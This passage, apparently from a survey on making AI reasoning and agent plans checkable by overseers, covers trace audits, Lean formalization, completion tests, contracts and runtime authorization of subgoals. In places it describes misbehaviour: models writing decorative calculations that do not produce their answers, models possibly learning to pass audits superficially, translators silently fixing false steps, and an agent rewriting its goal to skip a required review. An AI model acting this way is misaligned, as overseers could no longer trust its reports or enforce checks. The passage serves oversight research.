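...list_rules returned ['temperature', 'heart rate',
                        'breathing rate', 'white cells']
Calling evaluate_rule('temperature', '38.6 °C')...
...evaluate_rule returned 1
Calling evaluate_rule('heart rate', '104 per minute')...
...evaluate_rule returned 1
Calling evaluate_rule('white cells', '9,000 per microlitre')...
...evaluate_rule returned 0
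Calling add_points([1, 1, 0])...
...add_points returned 2
```

Each line and the sum are correct, but the trace lists four rules and evaluates only three. An audit that compares the two counts will flag the missing evaluation, and it requires no medical knowledge. The omission would be easy to miss in a paragraph of prose.

The audit only compares the number of rules with the number of evaluations. If the trace had evaluated a breathing rate of 24 and wrongly returned 0, it would have passed the audit with the same wrong total. It would also have passed if `list_rules` had left out breathing rate, because three rules would have matched three evaluations. If the patient's breathing rate had been a normal 16, the trace above would have failed the audit even though its total of 2 would have been right.

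### What the audits caught

Leng and his co-authors compared their structured model with a matched one that reasoned in free-form prose. On medical tasks that apply a formula, the structured model got 83.6% right and the free-form model 75.9%. On tasks that apply a list of rules, like the SIRS score, it got 43.2% right and the free-form model 38.4%. The structured model did worse on MATH500, which has competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. A fixed list of steps may suit tasks that follow a known procedure better than tasks where the main difficulty is finding one.

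On rule tasks, 21% of the traces that failed the audit for skipped rules had the right answer, compared with 47% of those that passed. Harder cases may explain some of the gap, since a confusing patient record could cause both skipped rules and other mistakes, but a failed audit is a useful warning either way.

The audit is much less useful for deciding which answers to accept, because more than half of the traces that passed were wrong. If the overall accuracy of 43.2% applies to the same traces, about 15% of them failed the audit, and rejecting those would have removed only about a fifth of the wrong answers. The accuracy gap between passing and failing traces might also shrink if developers rewarded a model for passing, since the model could learn to write one evaluation per rule without evaluating any rule more carefully.

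The arithmetic audit checked whether the calculations in a trace were exactly right. On formula tasks, 49% of traces failed it, but their answers were as accurate as those of the traces that passed. An overseer who rejected every failed trace would have discarded about half of the correct answers, and the remaining answers would have been no more accurate than the full set.

One possible explanation is rounding. The graders accepted answers within a tolerance, but the audit required exact equality. The body mass index of someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall is 22.857…, so a trace that gives 22.86 has the right answer but fails the audit. If most failures were of this kind, the result shows little except that the audit was too strict.

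The other explanation is that the written calculations did not produce the answers. The model might work out a result internally and write a plausible-looking calculation beside it. Evidence suggests that free-form reasoning often contains steps like this. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a single step and measured how much this altered the model's confidence in its original answer. They ran this test once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. They called a step decorative if the average was 0.005 or less. In Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, over 30% of the steps on a mathematics benchmark were decorative. Across the models they tested, most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations.

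So the second explanation is plausible, but the audit can't distinguish it from the first. Rerunning the audit with the graders' tolerance would help. If traces with large arithmetic errors still had accurate answers, it would be very unlikely that the answers came from the written sums. Changing a number in a structured trace and seeing whether the answer changes to match would directly test whether the answer depends on the written steps.

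A decorative step is mostly a nuisance to an overseer who can redo the calculation, because she can still use the declared inputs and operation to compute the right result and compare it with the answer. It is more serious if she wants to use the trace to predict how the model will behave on the next problem, because she may be studying a method the model doesn't use.

### Unusual sequences of steps

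Somebody has to think of each hand-written audit in advance. Leng and his co-authors also tried typicality audits, which train a probability model on a collection of traces and flag new traces to which the model assigns low probability. They found that these audits could also flag probable errors.

Results from Program Trace Prompting suggest why the order of steps might carry this information. Cohen and Cohen reduced each trace to its sequence of step names and measured how much the sequences varied within a task. Tasks with more varied sequences tended to have more of the errors that no single step explains (a correlation of 0.51). The number of steps was almost uncorrelated with these errors (0.04).

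The errors a typicality audit can detect depend on its probability model. Suppose the model is trained on SIRS traces that all contain four evaluations, but tracks only which step follows which. In those traces, an evaluation is followed by another evaluation three times out of four and by the final addition once. The model therefore gives four evaluations in a row a probability of (3/4)³ × 1/4, or about 11%, and three in a row (3/4)² × 1/4, or about 14%, so a trace that skips a rule looks slightly more typical than a complete one. A model of whole sequences would detect the omission, but it would need more examples and would flag any sound method that wasn't among them. Neither model would help if the writer skipped the same rule every time, because the omission would then be typical.

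Audits can be stricter when a program can generate the correct trace. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, chose eight such tasks, including factoring numbers and listing permutations, and required models to write their steps in a fixed set of forms. Simple programs could then compare the models' text with a correct trace. The researchers found models skipping parts of the search, going back to options they had already tried, and giving final answers that contradicted their own steps. In one number puzzle with a target of 24, a model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19. The method works only for tasks with a standard solution, and overseers have less need of a model for these tasks because they can generate the solution themselves.

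### Recording the reasons for an action

The same idea can apply to decisions. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a schema for records kept by AI agents that act over long periods. Each record has fields for a claim, its type, the evidence, the tests the claim failed, the missing information and the verdict. An agent may not store a memory, approve a plan or make any other lasting change without a record that includes a verdict, and a missing or incomplete record never counts as approval.

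In the main example, a planner wants to send a rescue boat through a flooded channel. A forecasting model gives the trip a 0.92 chance of success. The record also contains a low score for how well the forecast is supported (0.28) and a high score for how unfamiliar the conditions are (0.82). The unfamiliarity score exceeds a fixed limit, so the boat waits, and the record lists a current view of the channel as the missing information. A drone then finds debris in the channel. A revised record marks the route as rejected, and a separate record marks a longer route to the south as cleared. The original forecast stays in the log, so anyone can later see why the boat waited.

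The type field makes a planner separate claims that a fluent sentence combines. Chang and Chang's other example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons because children who take them do better at mathematics. The record splits this argument into an observed difference in scores, a claim that lessons cause the difference, and a recommendation about spending. The data could support the observation without supporting the causal claim, which the recommendation depends on.

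Nobody has yet shown that TRACE improves an agent's decisions. The numbers in the flood example are invented, and Chang and Chang leave the evaluation to future work. They describe a test in which two identical agents work for weeks, but only one has to justify what it stores in memory. They also list results that would count against the design, such as finding that removing the record's checks does not lead to more bad claims being accepted. They promise that each decision will come with reasons somebody can inspect, but not that the checks will lead to better decisions than simpler checks would. The results for semi-structured models lend TRACE little support, because those models solved problems with known answers and took no actions.

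### Well-formed and false

Chang and Chang acknowledge that their checks test whether a record's fields are consistent, and that a writer who invents evidence can fill in every field and pass. Leng et al. similarly report that a trace can pass every audit and still be wrong. Their audits typically miss steps that the model included but carried out badly.

An error can also come from misreading a familiar word. In a problem that Ling and colleagues describe, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has. The answer is 63, but the model converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267. It labelled the step, cited a premise and did the arithmetic correctly, and the checker did not catch the mistake.

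A stricter format could require the writer to declare such assumptions. In *LogicTrack* (2026), each step lists its background assumptions along with its premises and conclusion, and a logic solver checks whether the conclusion follows. Melanie's trace would then have to include the assumption that a quarter counts as 25 pennies. A person might notice this assumption and object to it, but the solver would accept the step because 267 follows from the stated premises and assumptions.

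## Writing steps that a program can partly check

The solver in *LogicTrack* can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises only if both are in a formal language. Few tasks can be written entirely in such a language. In the vaccine order, the sums can be formalized but the meaning of "wastage rate" can't. A format can keep formal content separate from the rest, so that a program checks as much as it can and a person or model answers a narrow question about what remains.

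*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for writing steps that a program can partly check. One model solves a problem in short numbered steps of prose, and another translates the steps into the language. A program and an auditing model then look for errors and report them to the first model, which revises its solution.

### Facts, constraints and steps

A trace in this language begins with the context of the problem, which has four parts:

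- Facts describe the starting conditions, such as a robot's position. They may change later.
- Assumptions stay true throughout, for example that moving north increases the robot's y-coordinate.
- Invariant constraints must hold after every step, for example that the robot never enters a forbidden cell.
- Goal constraints must hold only at the end, for example that the robot has reached its target.

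The trace also keeps a state, which is the current value of every variable. Each step then has one of four types:

- COMPUTE gives an expression that a program can evaluate, and the new value of the variable.
- ASSUME brings in a premise from the context.
- DEDUCE draws a conclusion from named premises by a named rule.
- CONCLUDE gives the final answer.

The library of deduction rules is very small. Modus ponens goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Conjunction joins two true claims into one. Transitivity goes from x = y and y = z to x = z. Direct deduction covers everything else.

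Here is the vaccine order in a simplified form of the language, with a spending limit of £5,000 added:

```
fact_1   needed = 240
fact_2   wastage = 0.05
fact_3   price = 18
a_1      assumption: the wastage rate is a share of all doses ordered
c_1      invariant:  cost <= 5000
c_2      goal:       order * (1 - wastage) >= needed
start    order = 0, cost = 0

step_1   ASSUME    a_1
step_2   DEDUCE    to find the order, divide needed by (1 - wastage)
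                   and round up
                   premises: fact_1, fact_2, step_1   rule: direct
step_3   COMPUTE   order = ceil(needed / (1 - wastage))
                   premises: step_2           result: order = 253
step_4   COMPUTE   cost = order * price
                   premises: fact_3, step_3   result: cost = 4554
step_5   CONCLUDE  order 253 doses for £4,554
```

### Four checks

The verifier applies four checks, and a trace must pass all of them:

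1. Structure. A program confirms that every step has the fields its type requires and cites only facts and earlier steps.
2. Constraints. A program tests the invariants at every state and the goals at the last one. If a constraint exists only in words, the auditing model judges it.
3. Steps. A program recalculates every COMPUTE step. For a DEDUCE step, the auditing model sees the premises, the rule and the claim, and decides whether the claim follows. For an ASSUME step, it decides whether the assumption is consistent with the context.
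4. Conclusion. The auditing model takes all the earlier claims as true and decides whether the final answer follows from them.

Suppose step 3 contains the mistake from the original paragraph and reads `order = needed * (1 + wastage)`, with a result of 252. The structure is still valid, but the constraint check multiplies 252 by 0.95, gets 239.4, and reports that the trace misses goal c_2. As before, redoing the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. The program also can't detect that step 3 no longer follows the instruction in step 2.

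Other mistakes fail other checks:

| Change to the trace | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Step 3 cites step 4 as a premise | Structure |
| Step 3 multiplies by 1.05 and gets 252 | Constraints |
| Step 3 has the right expression but records 263, and step 4 uses that number | Steps |
| Step 5 says to order 240 doses | Conclusion |

An order of 263 doses would meet both constraints, covering the clinic's needs at £4,734, so only the recalculation reveals the error.

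The error report identifies the step or constraint that failed, so the first model can fix that part without reworking the whole solution. The system then translates and checks the new solution, for up to five rounds. If no version passes, it returns the latest answer anyway. That is reasonable for raising a benchmark score, but an overseer would want the system to flag that the answer had failed.

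### Reading the problem before the solution

The constraint check caught the order of 252 only because goal c_2 was right. A translator that had already read the faulty paragraph might have written the goal as `order >= needed * 1.05`, which an order of 252 would have met. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues had one model write the context from the problem alone, then gave the translator that context along with the solution.

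They compared this arrangement with a single translation of problem and solution together. The tests used problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, as well as robot planning tasks and questions about family relationships in short stories:

| Correct answers | Context first | Single translation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 90.00% | 86.67% |
| Robot planning (150 tasks) | 94.67% | 88.44% |
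| Kinship (150 questions) | 69.33% | 70.67% |

The difference is one problem on AIME, two questions on kinship and about nine tasks on planning, so only the planning result gives much reason to think that the order matters. The researchers suggest that kinship stories contain few explicit constraints and that a separate pass to extract them may only add noise.

The separation is also incomplete, because the translator is instructed to add to the context any further assumptions stated in the solution. If one of these were that the wastage rate is a share of the doses needed, it would become part of the context, and an auditor checking the assumption against the context might well approve it. Checking against the original goal would still show that 252 is wrong, but a false assumption could pass if it didn't lead to a broken constraint.

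### What the checks added

Zhong and colleagues tested three models. The strongest was Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, an open model trained for reasoning. They compared VeryTrace with Natural Program, the format that has a model cite numbered premises, and with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to test its own draft:

| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Kinship |
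|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 83.33% | 60.33% | 36.00% |
| Natural Program | 83.33% | 68.33% | 58.33% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.67% | 70.00% | 70.33% |
| VeryTrace | 90.00% | 89.33% | 70.00% |

The AIME gain over the model alone is two problems out of 30, which could easily be luck. The planning gain is 87 tasks out of 300, and a simulator ran every plan to see whether it worked. Planning suits the language well, since the robot's position is a variable and each obstacle is a constraint. The language is a poor fit for kinship, where a program did less than 3% of the calculation checks, compared with about 81% on AIME, and VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification.

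Most of the planning gain, however, probably came from the explicit format, the audits and the chance to try again, rather than from the programs. When the auditing model took over the mechanical checks in another experiment, accuracy on AIME fell to 83.3%, the same as for the model alone. Planning success fell from 91% to 84% on medium-sized grids and from 82% to 77% on large ones, but rose from 98% to 99% on small ones. Those planning scores are still far above the 60% the model scored alone.

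None of these experiments tested an overseer weaker than the model it was checking. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking wrote the context, translated the solutions and did the audits in every case, so it was checking either its own work or a weaker model's. For example, VeryTrace raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on AIME from 3.33% to 26.67%, but the feedback came from a model that solves 83.33% of those problems unaided. A weak overseer could certainly run the programs, but it might not be able to translate a stronger model's solution correctly.

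Even with a strong auditor, the verifier accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and rejected 11.4% of sound ones.

### The direct-deduction rule

Suppose a story says that Ann is the mother of Ben's father, and the model concludes that Ann is Ben's grandmother. To use modus ponens, the model would have to state the conditional that if a woman is the mother of someone's father, she is that person's grandmother. The auditor could then judge the conditional separately. With direct deduction, the model gives only the premise and the conclusion, and the auditor has to supply the conditional.

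Direct deduction lets the language express any inference that the model can put into words. But a step that uses it lacks the structure that the other rules impose, which makes it much like a step in Natural Program. Three of the four worked examples of deduction in the translator's instructions use this rule, so the instructions do little to discourage it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their small library forces some reasoning into coarse steps, and they plan to add rules such as case analysis and induction.

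If a designer removed the fallback, some correct solutions would no longer fit the format. A milder option would be to keep the fallback but send every step that uses it to a more careful reviewer.

### Checking units

A program can catch some mistakes by checking the kinds of quantity involved, without any constraint specific to the problem. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) gives each value a type, such as whole number or fraction, and a unit, such as a count or an amount of dollars. A program then rejects operations whose types or units don't fit. It accepts multiplying 253 doses by a price to get an amount of money, but rejects adding a price to 253 doses. It would not catch the mistaken 5% margin, because 240 doses times 1.05 is still a number of doses.

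The idea comes from the Curry-Howard correspondence, a result in logic by which a proof matches a program and the statement it proves matches the program's type. Perrier treats a chain of well-typed steps from the premises to the answer as a certificate for the reasoning. The stricter of two standards for a certificate requires such a chain, and also requires that at least 80% of the steps meet their rules' conditions and at least 80% of the calculations have consistent units.

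Perrier tried this with GPT-5 on about 200 grade-school mathematics problems. Of the 514 attempts that met the strict standard, 91.6% had the right answer, compared with 42.4% of the 686 that didn't. Meeting the standard is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but these figures imply that the standard accepted about 10% of the wrong attempts and rejected 38% of the right ones. Only 56.3% of the problems had an attempt that met it.

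The reported gain in accuracy is less convincing because the baseline is weak. Voting among the attempts that passed a looser standard gave the right answer to 69.8% of the questions, while GPT-5 got 19.6% right when asked for only an answer. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.0% on the same benchmark for GPT-4o, an older model, when it reasoned step by step in ordinary prose. The types helped to sort good attempts from bad ones, but the format seems a poor way to get right answers.

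Perrier's rules also exclude some valid arithmetic. They forbid dividing by an amount of money, so a model can't work out how many $18 doses a clinic can buy with $4,554.

### Proofs in Lean

In Lean, the proof language used for the Riemann hypothesis result, a theorem starts as a goal. Each command, or tactic, either proves the goal or replaces it with subgoals. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a tactic can split the goal into two cases, one where n is even and one where n is odd.

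*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that Lean checks each tactic as it goes, and that a tactic that produces no error is sound even if the rest of the proof fails. But the proof is complete only when no subgoals remain. If a writer forgot the odd case, a subgoal would remain open, and the kernel, the small program that makes the final check, would not accept the theorem. Lean therefore also checks that the steps are enough to prove the whole theorem, whereas VeryTrace leaves this kind of check to the auditing model.

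The overseer still has to check that the theorem is the one she intended. In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), Miranda proposes that Lean check the proof while a person reads the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. He argues that reading these takes far less work than reading the proof, but warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Experts had already done that reading for the Riemann proof, because the statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified was part of the Mathlib library. Nobody could adjust it to suit the proof. Writing the context first is meant to give VeryTrace the same protection.

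Most subtasks have no vetted statement waiting in a library. Somebody has to write one, and it will usually be a model.

### Translating one step at a time

Safe, the system built by Liu and colleagues, uses Lean to check ordinary mathematical reasoning. For each step, a model writes a small theorem which says that the step's result follows from what came before. If the step rearranges an inequality, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the conclusion. A second model then makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. There are four possible outcomes:

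- The step needs no checking, perhaps because it only repeats something.
- The model fails to write a valid Lean statement.
- The statement has a proof.
- The statement has no proof yet.

When a statement goes unproved, the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have stopped too early. The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 statements, so rejecting every unproved step would have discarded the other 18.8%, including any that were correct. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network to estimate whether the whole solution was right, based on the sequence of outcomes.

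Safe used the scores to pick the best of five solutions. With Llama 3.1 on a set of competition problems, a single solution was right 49.1% of the time. Picking by the Lean outcomes alone raised this to 55.1%, compared with 58.1% for the best ordinary scoring model. Combining the two gave 60.0%. Safe also needed four to eight times as many model queries as an ordinary step-by-step scorer. Its results come from 2025, when provers were much weaker, but any prover that can run out of time will have ambiguous failures.

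A proof can also leave the model's own reasoning unchecked. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that automated provers search for any proof of the conclusion, and the one they find may differ from the written argument. As with decorative steps, this matters most to an overseer who relies on the model's method.

### Statements that mean something else

A statement can be valid Lean without expressing the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) attains its maximum. The faithful version assumes that the set is not empty and states that the function's value at some point x is at least as high as at every point y. The second omits the assumption, which makes the theorem false. The third swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", so it states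 only that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Attempts to prove the false one will at least fail, but the trivial one has a one-line proof that an overseer could mistake for success.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a valid Lean statement differs in meaning from the original, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and search tools, produced a valid Lean statement for 87.2% of them. Two judging models accepted 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 valid statements that the judges had rejected and agreed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27% of the agent's valid statements differed in meaning from the textbook's.

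With Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced many more valid statements, but the judges accepted a smaller share of them. Without any tools, it produced 54 valid statements, of which the judges accepted 45 (83%). With the error messages, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127 (63%). The share fell because a model can get a statement to compile by changing what it means.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid statements for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same material without any tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of their statements, but two other models reviewed these more closely and attributed only four of the rejections to the translation. The true error rate is uncertain because nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may both have been trained on the textbooks.

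This creates a different difficulty for a weaker overseer. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of good translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of its rejections that are justified is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10%, 79% of rejections are justified when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are justified when 1% are wrong. A judge that was useful for an older model may therefore produce mostly false alarms for a newer one that makes fewer errors.

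### Translators that fix mistakes

The textbook statements were nearly all true. An overseer checking a model's reasoning cares most about false steps, which carry a further risk that the translator will correct them.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 correct reasoning steps and made a subtly wrong version of each. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proved the translation of a wrong step, the translator had silently corrected the step. In one example, the researchers changed a 45 in a step to 51. The step also said that 3ˣ = 5, and the translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the premises were contradictory and any conclusion followed from them, including the wrong one. Given the correct step, the same translator properly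 declared x to be a real number.

All four models trained specially for translation did this often, and the one that handled correct steps best did it most. Cornish and colleagues think that training on provable statements teaches models to produce something provable. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness, since a translator could pass by turning every correct step into "0 = 0" and every wrong one into "0 = 1".

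*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows the same pattern. Experts found that it had misrepresented about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but about 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). Some errors arose when a student's mistake prevented the Lean statement from compiling and the system repaired it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Others arose when a student wrote something vague and the system turned it into a stronger claim. *Magenta* (2026) similarly instructs its translator not to correct or bypass faulty mathematics, but LeanSide's errors suggest that instructions alone won't prevent this.

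Another remedy is to check the translation separately. *FaithSieve* (2026) tells a model to judge only whether a Lean statement matches one step of a proof, and not to prove anything. The model separately scores criteria such as whether the objects are the same and whether each implication runs in the right direction. A statement passes only if its total score and all the critical scores are high enough.

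Whether a Lean statement faithfully translates a textbook statement is a much narrower question than whether a whole proof is right, but it can still be hard to answer. The grading instructions in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) require the grader to read the definitions that a statement uses, because a familiar word can have an unexpected meaning. One textbook statement that Zhang and colleagues used is that a nonempty set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in the Lean version but does not contain the identity matrix, so the Lean version is false. Three human reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

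## Giving each subtask its own completion test

A step in a proof is right if it follows from what came before. When an AI agent has to cancel a booking or install a program, the overseer also needs to know whether the agent has done it. A planner can help by giving each subtask a completion test as well as declared inputs and outputs. The test is a condition that the result must meet before the agent moves on.

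### Tests in a graph of subtasks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, present a system called VeriMAP. Its planner turns a task into a graph in which each node is a subtask and each arrow shows that one subtask needs another's result. Every value that passes along an arrow has a unique name. A second model, the worker, carries out the subtasks one at a time, and sees the overall task only if the planner lists it as an input. The first part of the vaccine order might look like this:

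```
{
  "id": "order_size",
  "name": "Work out how many doses to order",
  "instruction": "Find the smallest order that leaves enough usable
                  doses after wastage. Quote the sentence that gives
                  the wastage rate.",
  "input": ["USER_TASK"],
  "output": ["doses", "rate_source"],
  "verification": [
    {"name": "test_doses_whole", "type": "python",
     "code": "assert isinstance(outputs['doses'], int)"},
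    {"name": "test_doses_enough", "type": "python",
     "code": "assert outputs['doses'] * 0.95 >= 240"},
    {"name": "test_rate_source", "type": "llm",
     "content": "Check that the quoted sentence states the clinic's
                 expected wastage rate."}
  ]
}
```

The subtask that works out the cost would then list `order_size.doses` among its inputs.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the plan and all the tests. A Python interpreter ran the coded tests, and GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model that was also the worker, judged the rest. A subtask had to pass every test. If it failed, the worker got the error message and tried again, up to three attempts in all. After three failures, the planner wrote a new plan, with a limit of five rounds.

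Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools, with a planner and worker that had no tests, and with a version in which GPT-4o-mini simply checked each result against the subtask's instruction:

| Correct answers | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan without tests | Plan with generic check | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
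| Short programs | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programs | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Specific tests beat the generic check everywhere, though only barely on the news questions. They beat GPT-4.1 alone by only about three problems out of 74 on the harder programs and by almost nothing on the olympiad problems. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP did much better on the olympiad problems (68.4%, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone), but on the news questions it scored ten points lower than the generic check.

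Much of the benefit came from making a new plan when tests failed. When the researchers allowed only one plan, VeriMAP's score fell to 32.0% on the olympiad problems and 31.1% on the harder programs.

One olympiad problem shows what a specific test can add. It asks whether there is a number x for which no value of a satisfies

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The worker solved for a, saw that the denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, and gave both values as answers. But −2 is wrong, because the left side is then zero for every a. The generic check accepted −2 anyway. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the last subtask and attached a Python test. The worker's answer failed that test, and the worker then dropped −2.

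### Conditions visible in a screenshot

Many desktop tasks have no output that a short piece of code can easily test. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a planner instead writes a list of typically one to six subgoals, each with a condition that somebody could confirm by looking at the screen. For a task that involves adding a grammar checker to an office program, one entry might be:

```
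{
  "id": "subgoal_2",
  "description": "Install the LanguageTool extension in LibreOffice",
  "done": "The Extension Manager lists LanguageTool as installed"
}
```

Claude Opus 5 writes and applies the completion conditions, while a smaller model does the clicking and typing. Opus uses the current screenshot to decide whether to advance to the next subgoal, keep the current one or revise it. Under its instructions, an open window or a visible menu is not enough to show that a subgoal is complete, and Opus must not assume an action worked just because the agent tried it.

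The tests helped little by themselves. On 262 tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded 37.4% of the time alone and 41.2% with subgoals and checks, a difference of about ten tasks. An agent can learn from a completion test that it hasn't installed the extension, but it still has to know how to install it. Success rose to 67.9% when the system could hand difficult tasks over to Opus, and to 73.7% when the small model also watched for signs that Opus was in trouble. Opus alone succeeded 72.9% of the time.

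The verdicts also affect the handover. LEASH compares the small model's internal activations with those from earlier successes and failures, and labels many of those earlier steps by whether Opus judged their subgoal complete. A lax condition could therefore make a failing agent look like a successful one, which might delay the handover.

Using a screenshot to check a condition also limits what the condition can cover. In one photo-selection task, the small model had subgoals but no handover, and it produced an incorrect archive. A screenshot of the folder would show that the archive exists, but not whether it contains the right photos.

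### Contracts

A test that runs after a subtask is too late to prevent a mistake such as cancelling the wrong flight. A contract adds a precondition, which must hold before the work starts, to the postcondition, which must hold afterwards. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses contracts for both individual tools and whole procedures.

The Soteria system has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a reservation. The cancellation sub-plan's contract requires a valid reservation ID at the start. It guarantees that by the end the reservation will be cancelled, or unchanged if the rules don't permit cancellation. A planner can call the sub-plan as though it were a single tool. Given the request "Cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner calls the cancellation sub-plan and then the refund sub-plan.

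The planner writes its plan in a small formal language of states, actions and conditions for choosing between branches. Dafny, a program for verifying software, then checks the plan before the agent does anything:

- Each tool call must meet its precondition. If Σ is what the plan has established so far, g is the condition for taking this branch, and P is the tool's precondition, then Σ ∧ g must imply P.
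- The plan must not get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and some branch must be open wherever the plan has to choose.
- Every route through the plan must obey the policy. For example, a check that the passenger hasn't already flown must come before any cancellation.

Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking was made within the last 24 hours. Each step is reasonable, but Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks whether the passenger has already flown. When the planner calls a sub-plan, Dafny uses the sub-plan's contract instead of examining its steps again. Since the agent may still depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each tool call as it happens and blocks any that would break a rule.

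The planner doesn't write the rules. A model drafts them from the company's policy document, and people go through the policy clause by clause to correct the drafts. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| Tasks completed | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, ignoring violations | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
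| No safeguards, without a violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Soteria, without a violation | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules with any of the four models tested. This result is less informative than it sounds, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. In the third benchmark, the rules made Soteria finish fewer tasks than an agent that was free to ignore them. The rules require, for instance, that an agent read back each file it writes.

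The monitor seems to matter more than the advance verification. In an ablation with GPT-5.4-mini, 44% of the airline tasks were completed without a violation when the plan was unverified. Verification raised this to 46%, sub-plans to 50% and the monitor to 60%. But sub-plans did make verification much easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans eventually passed, compared with 38 of 60 without.

### Proving that a new subgoal is no broader

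Soteria's rules stay fixed while the agent works, but the agent's goals may change. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version and to direct live traffic to the selected version, but somebody must review the version between those two steps. After selecting an unreviewed version, the agent replaces its goal with one that omits the review and is complete when "production responds". A list of permitted actions would not stop the agent from directing traffic to the unreviewed version, because both actions are on the list.

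Under their proposal, the person in charge first approves a contract for the whole task. It sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the available resources, the outstanding obligations and the condition for completion. The agent can then propose a subgoal only with structured evidence that it is no broader than what the person approved. A program checks that:

- Every sequence of actions the subgoal could lead to is still permitted. If N is the set of those sequences, P is the set its parent goal allows, and R is the set the contract still allows after the actions already taken, then N must lie within P ∩ R.
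- The subgoal uses no additional resources.
- It keeps every obligation, such as the review, unless independent evidence shows that the agent has met it.
- Finishing it, along with any remaining work, guarantees that the parent goal's completion condition holds.
- The evidence applies to the current policy and the current state of the world.

The program runs these checks before the subgoal takes effect and again before each action that the contract protects. In the release example, "production responds" fails because production can respond without a review. If the program can't decide, the agent has to stop.

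The agent's written explanation of a subgoal does not affect the decision. Zhu and Wang assume that an attacker may control the planner, its explanations and any documents it reads, so persuasive text should not be able to create a permission. They also want a check that always gives a definite answer when the possible actions and states are finite. No such check exists for whether one goal written in ordinary English falls within another.

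The method leaves the hardest step, turning the original request into a contract, to a person or another model. The person in charge then has to notice if the contract permits something the requester did not intend. The method doesn't address effects that the contract leaves out, or whether the approved task was a good idea. It also suits some tasks much better than others. "Refund this customer no more than £50" is easy to translate into permitted actions and limits, but "write a tactful reply" is not.

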